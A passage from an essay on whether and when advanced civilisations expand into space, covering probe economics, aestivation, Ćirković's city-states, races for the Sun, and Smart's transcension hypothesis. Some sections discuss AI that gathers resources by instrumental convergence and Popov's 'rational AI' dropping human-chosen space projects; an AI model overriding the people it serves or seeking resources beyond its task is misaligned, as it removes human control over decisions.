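A civilisation can expand into space and improve its computers at the same time. The slow probes Ivliev proposes would take almost no resources from computing at home. Suppose the civilisation used 10¹⁶ watts, about 6 percent of Type I power, and launched one of his 10-kilogram probes each year. The probe's kinetic energy would be about one seven-billionth of the civilisation's yearly energy use. If the economy doubled every year, giving up that share of its resources would delay its growth by about six milliseconds.

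Energy used on a probe doesn't benefit from any later doubling at home. The best answer to this discounting argument is that the doublings end at a ceiling, and a civilisation that launches the probe reaches that ceiling milliseconds later than one that doesn't.

Ivliev puts the case for such probes as a simple condition:

**pV > c**

Here p is the probability, per billion years, that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation with only one home. V is the value it places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that backups would use. Ivliev argues that inward computing could rule out backups only if it were the better use of every unit of resources.

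The condition somewhat overstates the case for backups because it leaves out the chance that a backup fails or cannot restore what was lost. A fair test would multiply the left side by the chance of success. It would also count the research needed to design a reliable probe, whose cost could far exceed that of the launch energy. Even so, a rich civilisation that cared about its survival could easily afford it. Such probes add little computing, however, so this argument supports spreading early but gives little guidance on where a civilisation should do most of its computing.

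A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible, wherever it happens, has a further reason to launch early. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach. They are a negligible share of those within range, but by Ord's figures an average reachable galaxy shines as brightly as 5 billion Suns, so a year's delay gives up the output of about 16 billion Suns. Launching Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes at every galaxy in their range would take only six hours of one Sun's output. A civilisation that values only the computing it can use at home would lose almost nothing by waiting.

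### Waiting for faster ships

The prospect of better ships is another reason to delay. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes an "incessant obsolescence postulate", under which any probe that leaves will be beaten to its destination by a later one with more modern equipment. If this were always true, anyone who wanted the earliest arrival would never launch. But the paper notes that there is a best launch date, after which waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival.

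Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated that date. If ship speed doubles every h years and the trip would now take τ years, another year's wait shortens the trip by about τ × ln 2 ÷ h years. Waiting pays while this is more than one year, so the best time to leave is when

**travel time = h ÷ ln 2**

Heller estimated that travel speeds double every 15 years, based on the speeds of an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship leads to an earlier arrival only if the trip would take more than about 22 years with the current one. If a trip would take 100 years today, travellers would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years for a ship that makes it in 22, which gets them there 55 years from now instead of 100.

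The answer depends heavily on the assumed growth in speed. Andrew Kennedy, who published an earlier version of the calculation in 2006, assumed 1.4 percent a year. He found the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's star, six light-years away, was 712 years off. Heller's trend is rough because it dates Voyager 1's speed to 2015, although the craft was launched in 1977, and because progress has come in jumps.

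Very fast progress would make the wait short, because ships would soon approach the speed of light. In Heller's relativistic version, the energy available to each ship quadruples in the time that low speeds take to double. With a doubling time of 15 years, the best launch speed for Alpha Centauri is 19.6 percent of light speed. With a doubling time of one year, it is about 88 percent, and at that pace ships would need only three years of progress to get from the lower speed to the higher one. Even for a galaxy a billion light-years away, such fast progress would justify waiting only about eight more years.

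### Waiting for a colder universe

A much longer wait might be worthwhile for a different reason. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggest that advanced civilisations store resources now and compute later, when the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

The argument starts from the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. The coldest widely available place to put waste heat is the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin. This radiation cools as space expands, and in the far future its temperature will halve about every 12 billion years. It will stop cooling at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation produced by the accelerating expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect the cooling to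 take about 1.4 trillion years.

At that temperature, a joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now, an increase of about 100 doublings. The energy in the Earth's mass could then power more computation than all the energy in the observable universe could today.

Nobody could use much energy at such a low temperature, because even a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Two warmer cases from the same paper are more practical.

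| Case | Temperature (kelvin) | Gain in erasures per joule | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final temperature of the universe | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Point where cooling stops reducing errors | 10⁻⁸ | 270 million | 28 |
| All energy used within 10³³ years, in case matter decays | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 360,000 | 18 |

The second case arises because particles can tunnel through the barriers that hold a bit in place, and cooling does not prevent this. The background would be cold enough for this case to apply in about 270 billion years. In the third case, the civilisation's own waste heat keeps it warmer than the sky. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly would cut its temperature to a tenth, so each joule would erase ten times as many bits.

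It makes sense for a civilization to expand first and aestivate afterwards, as the aestivation hypothesis proposes. Each year of cooling would raise the value of stored energy by only about one part in 17 billion, while each year's delay in launching probes would lose about three times that share of the reachable galaxies. A brief expansion followed by a long sleep would also help explain why astronomers see no other civilizations.

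The small yearly return makes the plan sensitive to risk. If accident, theft or decay had more than a one in 17 billion chance of destroying the store each year, waiting would lose more on average than it gained. Sleepers would not experience the delay, but they would have to coordinate extremely well and defend their territory.

A civilisation would also have a reason to prevent waste while it slept. About 2.5 percent of the mass that forms stars ends up in black holes, and the civilisation could reduce this by adding dust to gas clouds so that the clouds broke up into smaller stars. Astronomers might then notice a shortage of hot, massive stars.

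### Why heat does not have to wait

Charles Bennett, who found the method for reversible computing, rejected the physical argument together with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. As Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out, the hypothesis assumes that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. A computer can also put entropy into any other matter that has not yet reached its maximum entropy. If a body has entropy S and could hold at most S_max with the same energy, then

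**erasures it can absorb = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)**

This formula does not include the temperature of the sky. The difference between S_max and S is called negentropy, and a computer can use one bit of it to erase one bit of memory at any time.

Suppose a computer has two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and one at 200, and each takes 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. A perfect heat engine running between them can power the computer as it erases bits and move the entropy from its memory into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 300 kelvin, the computer can have erased 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits without sending any heat into space. The universe today is full of matter at different temperatures, so a civilisation with good enough engines could use these differences now without losing anything.

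Waiting would begin to pay only after such differences had run out. Suppose all the matter in a store is at 300 kelvin and the sky is at 3. The only difference left to use is the one between the store and the sky. If the store holds C joules per kelvin, its temperature is T_R and the sky's is T, the number of erasures is

**N = C ÷ (k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))**

Waiting until the sky had cooled to 3 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin would give about 100 million times as many erasures. A civilisation that immediately cooled its store to 3 kelvin and then used each small further drop in the sky's temperature would gain almost nothing after the first round. Waiting would therefore be better at this stage, much as the hypothesis claims.

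Bennett and his coauthors argue that a civilisation could put off even this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large insulated container and using it as another place to put entropy. It could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more containers. Waiting would be worthwhile only once it controlled all the matter within reach and had used up every temperature difference inside it. Until then, the cooling of the sky is an extra reason to expand, because even cold, inert matter can be made into containers.

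This rebuttal is convincing in principle, but it depends on nearly perfect heat engines. A real computer that radiates waste heat into space at today's temperatures gives up some future computation. Starlight is an exception because it escapes into space whether or not anyone uses it, so a Dyson swarm would have little reason to wait unless its builders could stop the star from burning. Both sides also simplify the background radiation, and Bennett and colleagues warn that the limited number of photons available to any finite region might invalidate both arguments.

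The argument for running slowly is stronger than the argument for sleeping. A reversible computer saves energy by running slowly, but errors then have more time to build up. If an operation takes time τ, and friction adds a/τ to the entropy it produces while errors add bτ, the total is lowest when τ = √(a/b). A civilisation with plenty of hardware and little energy would do best to run at this speed, and it could start immediately.

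## Which goals and rivalries would lead to expansion

Calculations of when a civilisation should expand beyond its own star assume that it wants more computing power than that star can supply. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that machine civilisations would have little reason to go further. Others reply that nearly any goal requires resources, and that a few expansionists could fill a galaxy even if everyone else stayed home. This reply is weaker if one power can forbid others to leave. Rivalry in space over the next few decades may affect whether such a power emerges.

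### Empire-states and city-states

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) compared two simplified models of an advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and uses the resources of a growing volume of space. A "city-state" stays around its home star, perhaps with a few neighbouring systems, and tries to make better use of what it has. He expected real civilisations to mix the two but to resemble the city-state more closely.

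Ćirković assumed that even a city-state would use all the energy of its home system, which for humanity would mean doubling its power use 44 more times. It would also watch the rest of the Galaxy with telescopes and miniature probes, much as Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. He therefore disagrees with expansionists mainly about what happens after a civilisation has built a Dyson swarm.

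Ćirković's central argument is that machines may lack the biological motives for expansion. Natural selection favoured living things that had many offspring and filled every available habitat. Minds that copy themselves as software would have no genes to pass on and might face no competition for living space. He accused many futurists of inconsistency because they explain human expansion by biology and then expect machines to keep expanding without it.

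He also thought that a city-state could get what it wanted at home. Better technology would get more out of the same resources, and its members could reshape virtual worlds far more freely than physical ones. Even the death of their star would not force them to move, because Ćirković estimated that the gravity of its remnant could supply at least ten times the star's fusion energy.

An empire, by contrast, would have to spend resources on conquest and control. Ćirković judged that Spain and Portugal lost more from their colonies than they gained. If other civilisations already held the best sites, expansion would mean war, and an arms race would use up resources that both sides wanted for other purposes. Forces strong enough to hold distant stars could also turn on their own citizens. He also objected on ethical grounds that colonists would contaminate or destroy any life they found. He considered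 his historical argument, which compares about two dozen empires with countless city-states, his weakest.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that the energy the Sun emits in six hours could launch probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. This undermines Ćirković's claim, made five years earlier, that interstellar expansion would probably always require a lot of resources. His points about war and tyranny do not depend on how much energy a launch takes.

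The argument about motives has a gap, because a civilisation that loses one reason to expand may have others. Ćirković himself suggested a replacement for biological drives. He quoted the historian of science Steven Dick, who holds that the main force in cultural evolution is the effort to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence. A civilisation driven by that effort would have a reason to expand into space once its computers neared their physical limits.

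### Would a rational AI bother?

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio conclude that electronic minds "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because they expect these minds to evolve without natural selection. They suggest that such minds could last a billion years and perhaps lead quiet, contemplative lives.

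Rees and Livio do not expect these minds to stay on their home planets. Electronic minds need neither air nor liquid water, and they might prefer to build large structures in weightlessness. Rees and Livio also conclude that humans will be unable to understand such minds' motives. If so, nobody can be confident that the minds would be contemplative or lack ambition. Centauri Dreams (2008), a website about interstellar flight, warned in a discussion of Ćirković's paper that people tend to attribute human motives to non-human civilisations.

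The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argues that good judgement could stop a civilisation from expanding, even without a loss of instinct. According to Ivliev's account of Popov's May 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more and more decisions to AI. If people want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the project. Rudolf Albrecht anticipated the idea in a 1988 chapter, arguing that the technology needed for space travel could change the motives for going, and that humans might become passengers in systems they had built.

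Popov's view has some historical support. The United States sent people to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and stopped soon after it won. But companies now plan orbital computers because they hope to make money and avoid delays on the ground, and an AI that shared those aims would have no reason to object to building them.

Ivliev accepts that an AI might cancel prestige projects, but replies that whether a project is rational depends on the goal. An AI could reject a crewed voyage and still approve a small probe that carried archives, the genomes of endangered species or instruments to study a living planet. It might also want spare computing capacity that a disaster at home could not destroy. Popov's argument therefore applies only to expansion that people wanted for poor reasons.

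### Why most goals need resources

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including gathering resources. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems, cure diseases or make paper clips can do more of it with more energy and matter. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. This directly counters Ćirković's argument, because an AI would have a reason to expand even without an inherited urge to spread, as long as it had a goal and could see that more resources would help.

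Bostrom extended the argument to goals that concern one small place. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to calculate how best to run the planet, or to defend it.

Distance weakens this extension, because a colony's answers may take thousands of years to come back. The argument for interstellar expansion is therefore strongest for goals whose results count wherever they occur, such as increasing the total number of happy lives.

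A limited appetite for resources also weakens the argument, though less than one might expect. Suppose an AI has x times the resources it considers essential, and values them at 1 − 1/x. This value stays below 1, and an AI with a million times the essential amount is within a millionth of that limit. Suppose also that an expedition would use a fraction c of the AI's resources and have a probability q of multiplying them many times over. For small c, the AI would lose about c/x in value by using these resources and gain about q/x on average. Both amounts are tiny, but the expedition is worthwhile whenever q is greater than c.

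The result changes if the colony might attack its founder. If the expedition adds a probability r that the AI loses everything, the condition becomes approximately

**q − c > r × x**

With x at one million, even an expedition that used no resources and was sure to succeed would be a mistake if it added a risk of more than one in a million. An AI that already has nearly everything it wants should therefore care little about the resources a probe uses and a great deal about creating a rival. This reasoning supports Ćirković's warnings about conflict better than his own argument about lost instincts does.

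The same reasoning favours expeditions that make the AI safer. A backup that removes more risk of total loss than it adds would be worthwhile at almost any level of wealth. Ivliev's slow, controlled probes could meet this condition, especially if some were archives that never copied themselves.

### When one exception is enough

Even if most machine civilisations preferred to stay at home, a few might not. Ivliev argues that universal refusal is a strong assumption, because a small minority that valued survival or science could seed a large region over millions of years. If N independent groups are able to launch a self-replicating probe, and each has a probability p of ever doing so,

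**chance of at least one departure = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each of 1,000 groups has a 1 percent probability of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is 99.996 percent. For an even chance that none leaves, each group's probability would have to be below 0.07 percent.

A very large number of groups could send probes because the energy needed is small. At Shulman's figure of a million watts per person, one person's share would supply the kinetic energy of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe in about 17 months. Once a Dyson swarm is complete, one trillionth of the Sun's output would supply the same energy in about an eighth of a second. A rule against leaving would then have to cover individuals as well as governments and companies.

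The formula assumes that the groups decide independently. If they all ran copies of the same AI system, or all found the same argument convincing, they might all refuse. If there is a 30 percent chance that some shared reason keeps everyone at home, the chance of a departure cannot exceed 70 percent, however many groups there are. Popov's rational AI could provide a shared reason if rational systems tended to reach the same conclusions. Ivliev replies that AI does not remove differences in values and may sharpen them.

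A single departure also fills a galaxy only if the colonies send out colonies of their own. Ivliev cites a 1998 model by Geoffrey Landis in which some colonies continue to expand and others stop, so settlement can spread in patches and leave large regions empty. If each colony founds a random number of successful colonies, with an average of 2, a line of colonies has a 20 percent chance of dying out. At an average of 1.5 the chance is 42 percent, and at 1 or below the line eventually dies out. Machines that faithfully copied their instructions would be more likely to keep expanding than settlers who could lose interest.

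### Selection among those who leave

Once some groups expand and others do not, the groups that expand come to hold most of the resources, even if they are no wiser and their goals are no better. Suppose they start with one millionth of a civilisation's resources. If their holdings keep doubling while everyone else's stay fixed, they catch up after 20 doublings.

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* applies this reasoning to the frontier. Colonists who put more effort into speed reach unclaimed stars first and launch the next wave, so fast-moving groups come to dominate the frontier. A small advantage is enough, because over 100,000 light-years, ships that average 10.1 percent of light speed arrive almost 10,000 years before ships that average 10 percent.

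Natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its differences and leaves unequal numbers of copies. It could therefore act on machines, although Rees and Livio assume that it ends with biology. AI developers already choose which models to copy and which to retire, but they select for usefulness to customers, not for an urge to spread. Machines that copied themselves across a galaxy would have to adapt to different materials and energy sources, and signal delay would make it hard to keep them all the same.

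A careful designer could slow this process with exact copying and error checks. Selection also cannot explain the first departure, because there are no colonists to select among until somebody leaves. Even in living things, evolution does not produce a general desire to expand. Animals move towards places where their ancestors would have found food or safety, which empty space does not offer.

A race for the frontier could waste much of what the racers want. In the simplest economic model of a contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and n equal rivals together spend

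**share of the prize spent = (n − 1) ÷ n**

Two rivals between them use up half the value of the prize, and ten use up 90 percent. Hanson's title refers to this kind of waste. Ćirković thought the prospect was almost enough to refute expansionism, because a civilisation that foresaw it would choose another path. But foresight alone does not stop a race, because a rival that held back alone would lose its chance at the prize, even though all would gain if everyone held back. The rivals would need an enforceable agreement.

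### Whether one power could forbid departures

A singleton could provide that enforcement, because no rival could stop it from controlling every large launcher and inspecting every ship. It might also have a motive besides avoiding a race. Physicists do not know whether any experiment could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Ćirković named this as one of the few dangers that might destroy even a very advanced civilisation. If an experiment could trigger it, and each of a billion independent colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, it would almost certainly happen. The one-exception argument would then be a reason to prevent expansion.

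A ban would have to last for a very long time. For an even chance of holding for a million years, its risk of failure would have to be less than one in 1.4 million each year. But a single escape would not necessarily defeat it, because the singleton could send a faster ship in pursuit:

**time to catch up = head start × v₁ ÷ (v₂ − v₁)**

Here v₁ is the escaping ship's speed and v₂ is the pursuer's. A pursuer at 10 percent of light speed could catch a probe that left nine years earlier at 1 percent within a year. A probe that left one year earlier at 80 percent would stay ahead of a pursuer at 99 percent for another 4.2 years, almost long enough to reach Alpha Centauri. In either case, the pursuer would first have to find a small, dark object in interstellar space.

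Relying on such a ban would undermine one of Ćirković's reasons for favouring city-states. He feared that empires would become tyrannies, but keeping everyone at home would require permanent surveillance of anyone able to build a probe. Even without rivals, the singleton would expand if its goals required more resources than one star could supply. A civilisation would stay at home permanently only if its ruling power wanted little from other stars and could restrain everyone who wanted more.

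Early settlers could also limit later expansion by occupying stars and defending them. Defenders would have their own star's energy nearby, while attackers would have to send theirs across interstellar space. Attackers 100 light-years away would also see the defenders as they were a century earlier, and their weapons would take at least another century to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes about 31 years to build a Dyson swarm, so a target that looked like a small mining base could have a complete swarm by the time the weapons arrived.

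Attackers would have one important advantage because a defender cannot see a laser beam before it arrives. No one knows which side would win. If defence is much easier, the first wave of settlement might permanently decide who holds each star, and selection for faster ships would end once no unclaimed stars were left.

Settlers who could hold their territory might also choose to leave it mostly unused, perhaps to protect living planets or to deny resources to an aggressive rival. Ćirković cites a related idea, that efficient city-states might contain would-be empires. But to contain them across a galaxy, the defenders would have to reach most of its stars first, so their territory would grow even if their computing did not. Even civilisations that plan to do nearly all their computing at home therefore have a reason to send probes early, to block rivals.

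### Rivalry over launches and sunlight

Governments and companies may settle some of these questions long before anyone can reach another star. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first group to industrialise the solar system could gain an enormous advantage, and that early claims to other star systems might become permanent. Existing law would do little to prevent this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but American law lets companies own what they mine there. No treaty limits how many solar collectors one owner may put around the Sun.

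The United States already leads in launches. In a November 2026 discussion in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Tom Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, considered why SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They asked whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space.

One possible tool is Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can destroy a climbing missile could in principle also destroy a rocket carrying satellites. Each interceptor would pass over a given launch site only briefly, so the system would need a great many of them. A country with most of the world's launch capacity could launch that many more easily than its rivals could.

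Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with ground-based lasers, or strike American launch sites. Interceptors that could stop every rocket might also stop a nuclear missile and so undermine deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

A lead could matter even without violence. Suppose two powers build Dyson swarms with the same starting equipment and the same doubling time, and continue until they have together captured all the sunlight. The one that started first ends up with

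**leader's share = 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(−lead ÷ doubling time))**

| Lead at the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 53% | 67% |
| 6 months | 59% | 67% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | 80% | 99.98% |
| 2 years | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

Faster growth makes the same head start far more valuable. With the six-month doubling time that Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires, a one-year lead would give the leader four-fifths of the Sun's output.

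A rival could cancel that lead by starting with four times as much equipment. It would have four times as much to invest if its industry on Earth had doubled every six months during the year it waited. A head start in space is therefore decisive only if industry grows faster there than on Earth, the rival cannot launch, or industry on Earth has run out of room.

The last two conditions could occur together. Parrack and Davidson also ask whether strength in space could offset the United States' disadvantage if China's industry grew faster on the ground. By Binder's figures, solar panels on all of China's land would deliver about 380 terawatts. One square kilometre of panels on Mercury, the starting point of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, would deliver about 3 gigawatts. If that output doubled every six months, it would pass China's total in about eight and a half years. China could respond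 by building its own swarm, unless the leader in space stopped it from launching.

Forethought lists several other advantages for whoever moves first. Useful orbits are scarce. A company that launches more often has more chances to improve its designs and space robots. Once it can make equipment from material already in space, it no longer has to launch that mass from Earth, so its early lead could keep growing.

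Sunlight is harder to claim, because a latecomer could put collectors closer to the Sun and shade those farther out. The leader could respond by building even closer, up to the point where collectors would overheat. Arriving first would therefore guarantee lasting control only if the leader could also defend the inner orbits.

A power that controlled most of the Sun's output could probably decide who left the solar system. Laser-driven probes need a powerful beam to accelerate, and the controlling power could refuse to supply one or block one that a rival built. Rivals would still have rockets, but these would be slower and easier to catch. The contest for the Sun could therefore determine whether the one-exception argument ever applies to civilisation from Earth. If several powers shared the swarm, any one of them could begin the expansion by launching its own probes.

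Governments could also negotiate before any of this happens. Parrack and Davidson consider why the prospect of American dominance in space could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race takes place.

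## The hypothesis that all advanced civilisations turn inward, and the astronomical evidence

If one group that keeps expanding could settle a galaxy, a preference for staying at home explains an empty sky only when practically everyone shares it. In his transcension hypothesis, Smart proposes that turning inward is a stage every advanced civilisation reaches, much as every healthy child reaches puberty. Astronomers cannot see a civilisation that has withdrawn into tiny machines, but they can look for heat from those that have not. They have searched about 100,000 galaxies and five million nearby stars without a confirmed detection.

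### Smart's argument

Smart published the hypothesis in 2002 and revised it in his 2012 paper. The argument has four steps:

1. The universe develops as well as evolves. In living things, evolution produces variety that nobody could predict, while development turns an egg into an adult by a predictable route. Identical twins differ in many small ways but grow up and age on the same schedule. Smart thinks civilisations also differ in detail but mature in the same way.
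2. History shows the direction. The most complex things have appeared in ever smaller places and have used space, time, energy and matter ever more intensively. Smart calls this STEM compression, after the initials of the four.
3. The trend ends at something like a black hole. In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, gathering energy, travelling forward in time and merging with other civilisations.
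4. Civilisations that resist and stay in ordinary space are developmental failures, which become very rare as civilisations mature.

Smart also suggests that advanced civilisations might leave no message behind because they consider it unethical. He thinks a one-way message or probe would reduce diversity by making its receivers more alike.

The hypothesis also depends on the order of inventions. In Pri5c0's summary of the first paper, *Practical Cosmology* (2002), a civilisation becomes able to transcend shortly after it becomes able to expand, and then transcends. The gap would have to be very short to prevent expansion. Launching one of Ivliev's slow probes takes only as much energy as a large power station produces in half a day, so a civilisation could send one long before it could build anything like a black hole.

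### Why the biological analogy is weak

An embryo develops predictably because its ancestors reproduced for billions of years and natural selection removed the genes that failed. A universe would need ancestors, inherited traits and some form of selection to develop in the same sense. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed something like this, in which black holes produce new universes, but no observation supports it. Smart says his own case depends on the universe being "a replicating system".

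A reader of Smart's essay objected that people raised in different cultures end up with very different beliefs, and that development looks reliable partly because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart replied that old people everywhere are more predictable than children, and that mature bodies are more stable than embryos. Civilisations on different planets would not share ancestors or genes, as these organisms do, so one cannot infer from human ageing that they would all mature alike.

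Development also fails too often to support Smart's hypothesis that all advanced civilisations turn inward. He calls civilisations that resist doing so "statistically very rare", but if a million had arisen, a failure rate of just one in 100,000 would leave ten free to expand.

### Whether history shows compression

Smart draws on figures from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who compares systems by the power that flows through each kilogram. The first five rows below give Chaisson's approximate values. The others are rough calculations for comparison.

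| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society, per kilogram of people | 50 |
| Modern society, per kilogram of everything people have built | 0.016 |
| Car engine | 700 |
| AI chip | 1,000 |

Chaisson's values rise steadily, but the value for modern society depends on which mass is used to calculate power density. Humanity's 18 terawatts come to about 50 watts per kilogram of human bodies, but most of that power runs machines and heats buildings. Elhacham and colleagues estimated in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (2020) that people have built about 1.1 trillion tonnes of objects. If the power is divided by that mass instead, society has a lower power density than plants. The measure also does not track intelligence well, since a car engine has nearly 50 times the power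 density of a brain.

Computer parts have shrunk a millionfold since the 1940s, when electronic valves were several centimetres long. Neighbouring transistors on a modern chip are about 50 nanometres apart. But people also built far more computers over the same period and housed them in larger buildings. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the recent growth in AI computing. The mass of everything people have built has doubled about every 20 years. Someone could cite these trends to argue, just as confidently, that civilisations expand outward.

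### Barrow's scale and the distance left to go

In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed a reverse of the Kardashev scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can control. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) lists the scale's seven levels.

| Level | What the civilisation controls | Approximate size in metres |
|---|---|---|
| I | Objects of its own size | 1 |
| II | Genes | 10⁻⁷ |
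| III | Molecules | 10⁻⁹ |
| IV | Single atoms | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| V | Atomic nuclei | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| VI | Elementary particles | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Omega | Space and time | 10⁻³⁵ |

Humanity has partly reached level IV, since researchers can move single atoms into place. But Barrow's scale measures control over matter, which does not always lead to better computers. Physicists first split nuclei in the 1930s and now routinely collide elementary particles, yet nobody knows how to build a computer with working parts smaller than a nucleus.

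Smart's trend would also have to continue far beyond anything observed. The spacing of computer parts has halved 20 times in about 80 years, and it would have to halve another 91 times to reach the bottom of Barrow's scale. The first nine or so would bring it down to the size of an atom. Beyond that, engineers would need a kind of part that no one has designed.

Control over smaller things has so far required larger machines. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which studies elementary particles, is a ring 27 kilometres around. Probing shorter distances takes more energy, and a ring with magnets of the same strength would have to be about 5,000 light-years around to probe 10⁻³⁵ metres. Better methods might avoid this, but on present physics a civilisation would have to expand enormously to reach the last level.

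The philosopher Clément Vidal combines Barrow's scale with Kardashev's. He expects advanced civilisations to gather around black holes, where they could extract a great deal of energy and explore the densest forms of computing. In a 2010 paper, he argued that from a human point of view there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The smallest meaningful length is 35 factors of ten below a metre, while the visible universe is only about 27 above it. But counting factors of ten does not measure how much computing each scale could support. Five of the 35 smaller factors lie between the size of an atom and the size of its nucleus, where engineers know of no parts to build with.

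### What a black hole could do for its users

By Lloyd's formulas, a black hole is the densest possible computer, but its users also need to get the answers out. Entering the hole would not help. Inside a non-rotating black hole, the longest time anyone can survive is

**time left = π × G × M ÷ c³**

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the hole and c the speed of light. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, the formula gives 15 microseconds. A mind running a million times faster than a person would experience that as 15 seconds. In the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which has the mass of about 4 million Suns, anyone inside would have about a minute and could not send a result to the outside.

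A civilisation could instead stay outside and read the answer from Hawking radiation, the faint glow that a black hole should emit as it evaporates. A black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin and would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. The sky is warmer, at 2.7 kelvin, so the hole now absorbs more radiation than it emits and will not start to shrink for hundreds of billions of years.

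Small black holes are hotter than large ones and return information much sooner. The physicists Gia Dvali and Zaza Osmanov argue in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations would eventually use small black holes in quantum computers. They also expect the radiation to make these computers detectable, because a black hole emits every kind of particle, including neutrinos that detectors on Earth might pick up.

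Such a computer would be very bright. A black hole of about 11,000 tonnes would emit neutrinos with an energy of about a trillion electronvolts, which the IceCube detector in Antarctica can register. It would evaporate in about eight minutes and shine with nearly 4,000 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. To keep it from evaporating, its users would have to push in seven tonnes of matter a second, against that radiation, through an opening about 50,000 times narrower than a proton. Dvali and Osmanov therefore give astronomers something to look for, but their proposal does not explain why the sky looks empty.

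Black holes would be more useful for powering computers at a safe distance, but the energy from infalling gas would still end up as heat. Vidal suggests looking for intelligence in systems where a dense object pulls gas from a companion star. Many pairs of stars do this naturally, and according to Centauri Dreams, such a civilisation "may well be indistinguishable from an X-ray binary". Finding another such pair cannot support Vidal's theory unless the theory predicts how an inhabited pair would differ from a natural one.

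Smart's forward time travel works, but it slows computing down. Time passes more slowly near a black hole, by a factor of √(1 − r_s/r) at distance r from the centre of a hole of radius r_s. A computer hovering 1 percent of the hole's radius above its surface would run at a tenth of its normal speed as seen from far away. That would help someone who wanted to skip to the distant future, but pausing the program would do the same without a black hole.

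A civilisation could end at a black hole without making anything denser. The average density of a black hole falls as the square of its mass, and one with the mass of 136 million Suns is no denser than water. A civilisation would have to expand outward to make one, because it would need to gather matter from a large part of a galaxy.

### Smart's predictions for searches

To his credit, Smart makes predictions. He expects each civilisation's accidental radio leakage to stop reliably as its machines overtake biological intelligence. He also expects astronomers to find a "galactic transcension zone", an inner ring of the Galaxy where planets with signs of life are unusually scarce because older civilisations there have already turned inward.

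The leakage test would probably have nothing to observe, even if he is right:

**civilisations leaking now = civilisations ever formed × years of leakage ÷ age of the Galaxy**

If a million civilisations had formed over 10 billion years and each leaked radio signals for 200 years, the expected number leaking at any moment would be 0.02. Even if astronomers saw one fall silent, turning inward would not be the only possible explanation. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that humanity has already become quieter, because it now sends much of its communication through cables and optical fibre and no longer uses the most powerful Cold War radars.

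Astronomers would need a census of living planets across much of the Galaxy to find the missing ones, and no existing telescope can provide it. Even a shortage near the centre would not prove that civilisations had turned inward, because stars are more crowded there and nearby stellar explosions might have prevented life from lasting.

Loeb pointed to waste heat as evidence that is easier to look for, since even the most advanced civilisation has to get rid of it. Turning inward would hide a civilisation only if it also limited its power use.

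### Looking for heat from whole galaxies

A Dyson swarm dims a star's visible light and re-emits the absorbed power as infrared. A swarm at 300 kelvin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. The WISE space telescope mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths, including 12 and 22 micrometres, so astronomers could use its data to look for swarms that cover much of a galaxy.

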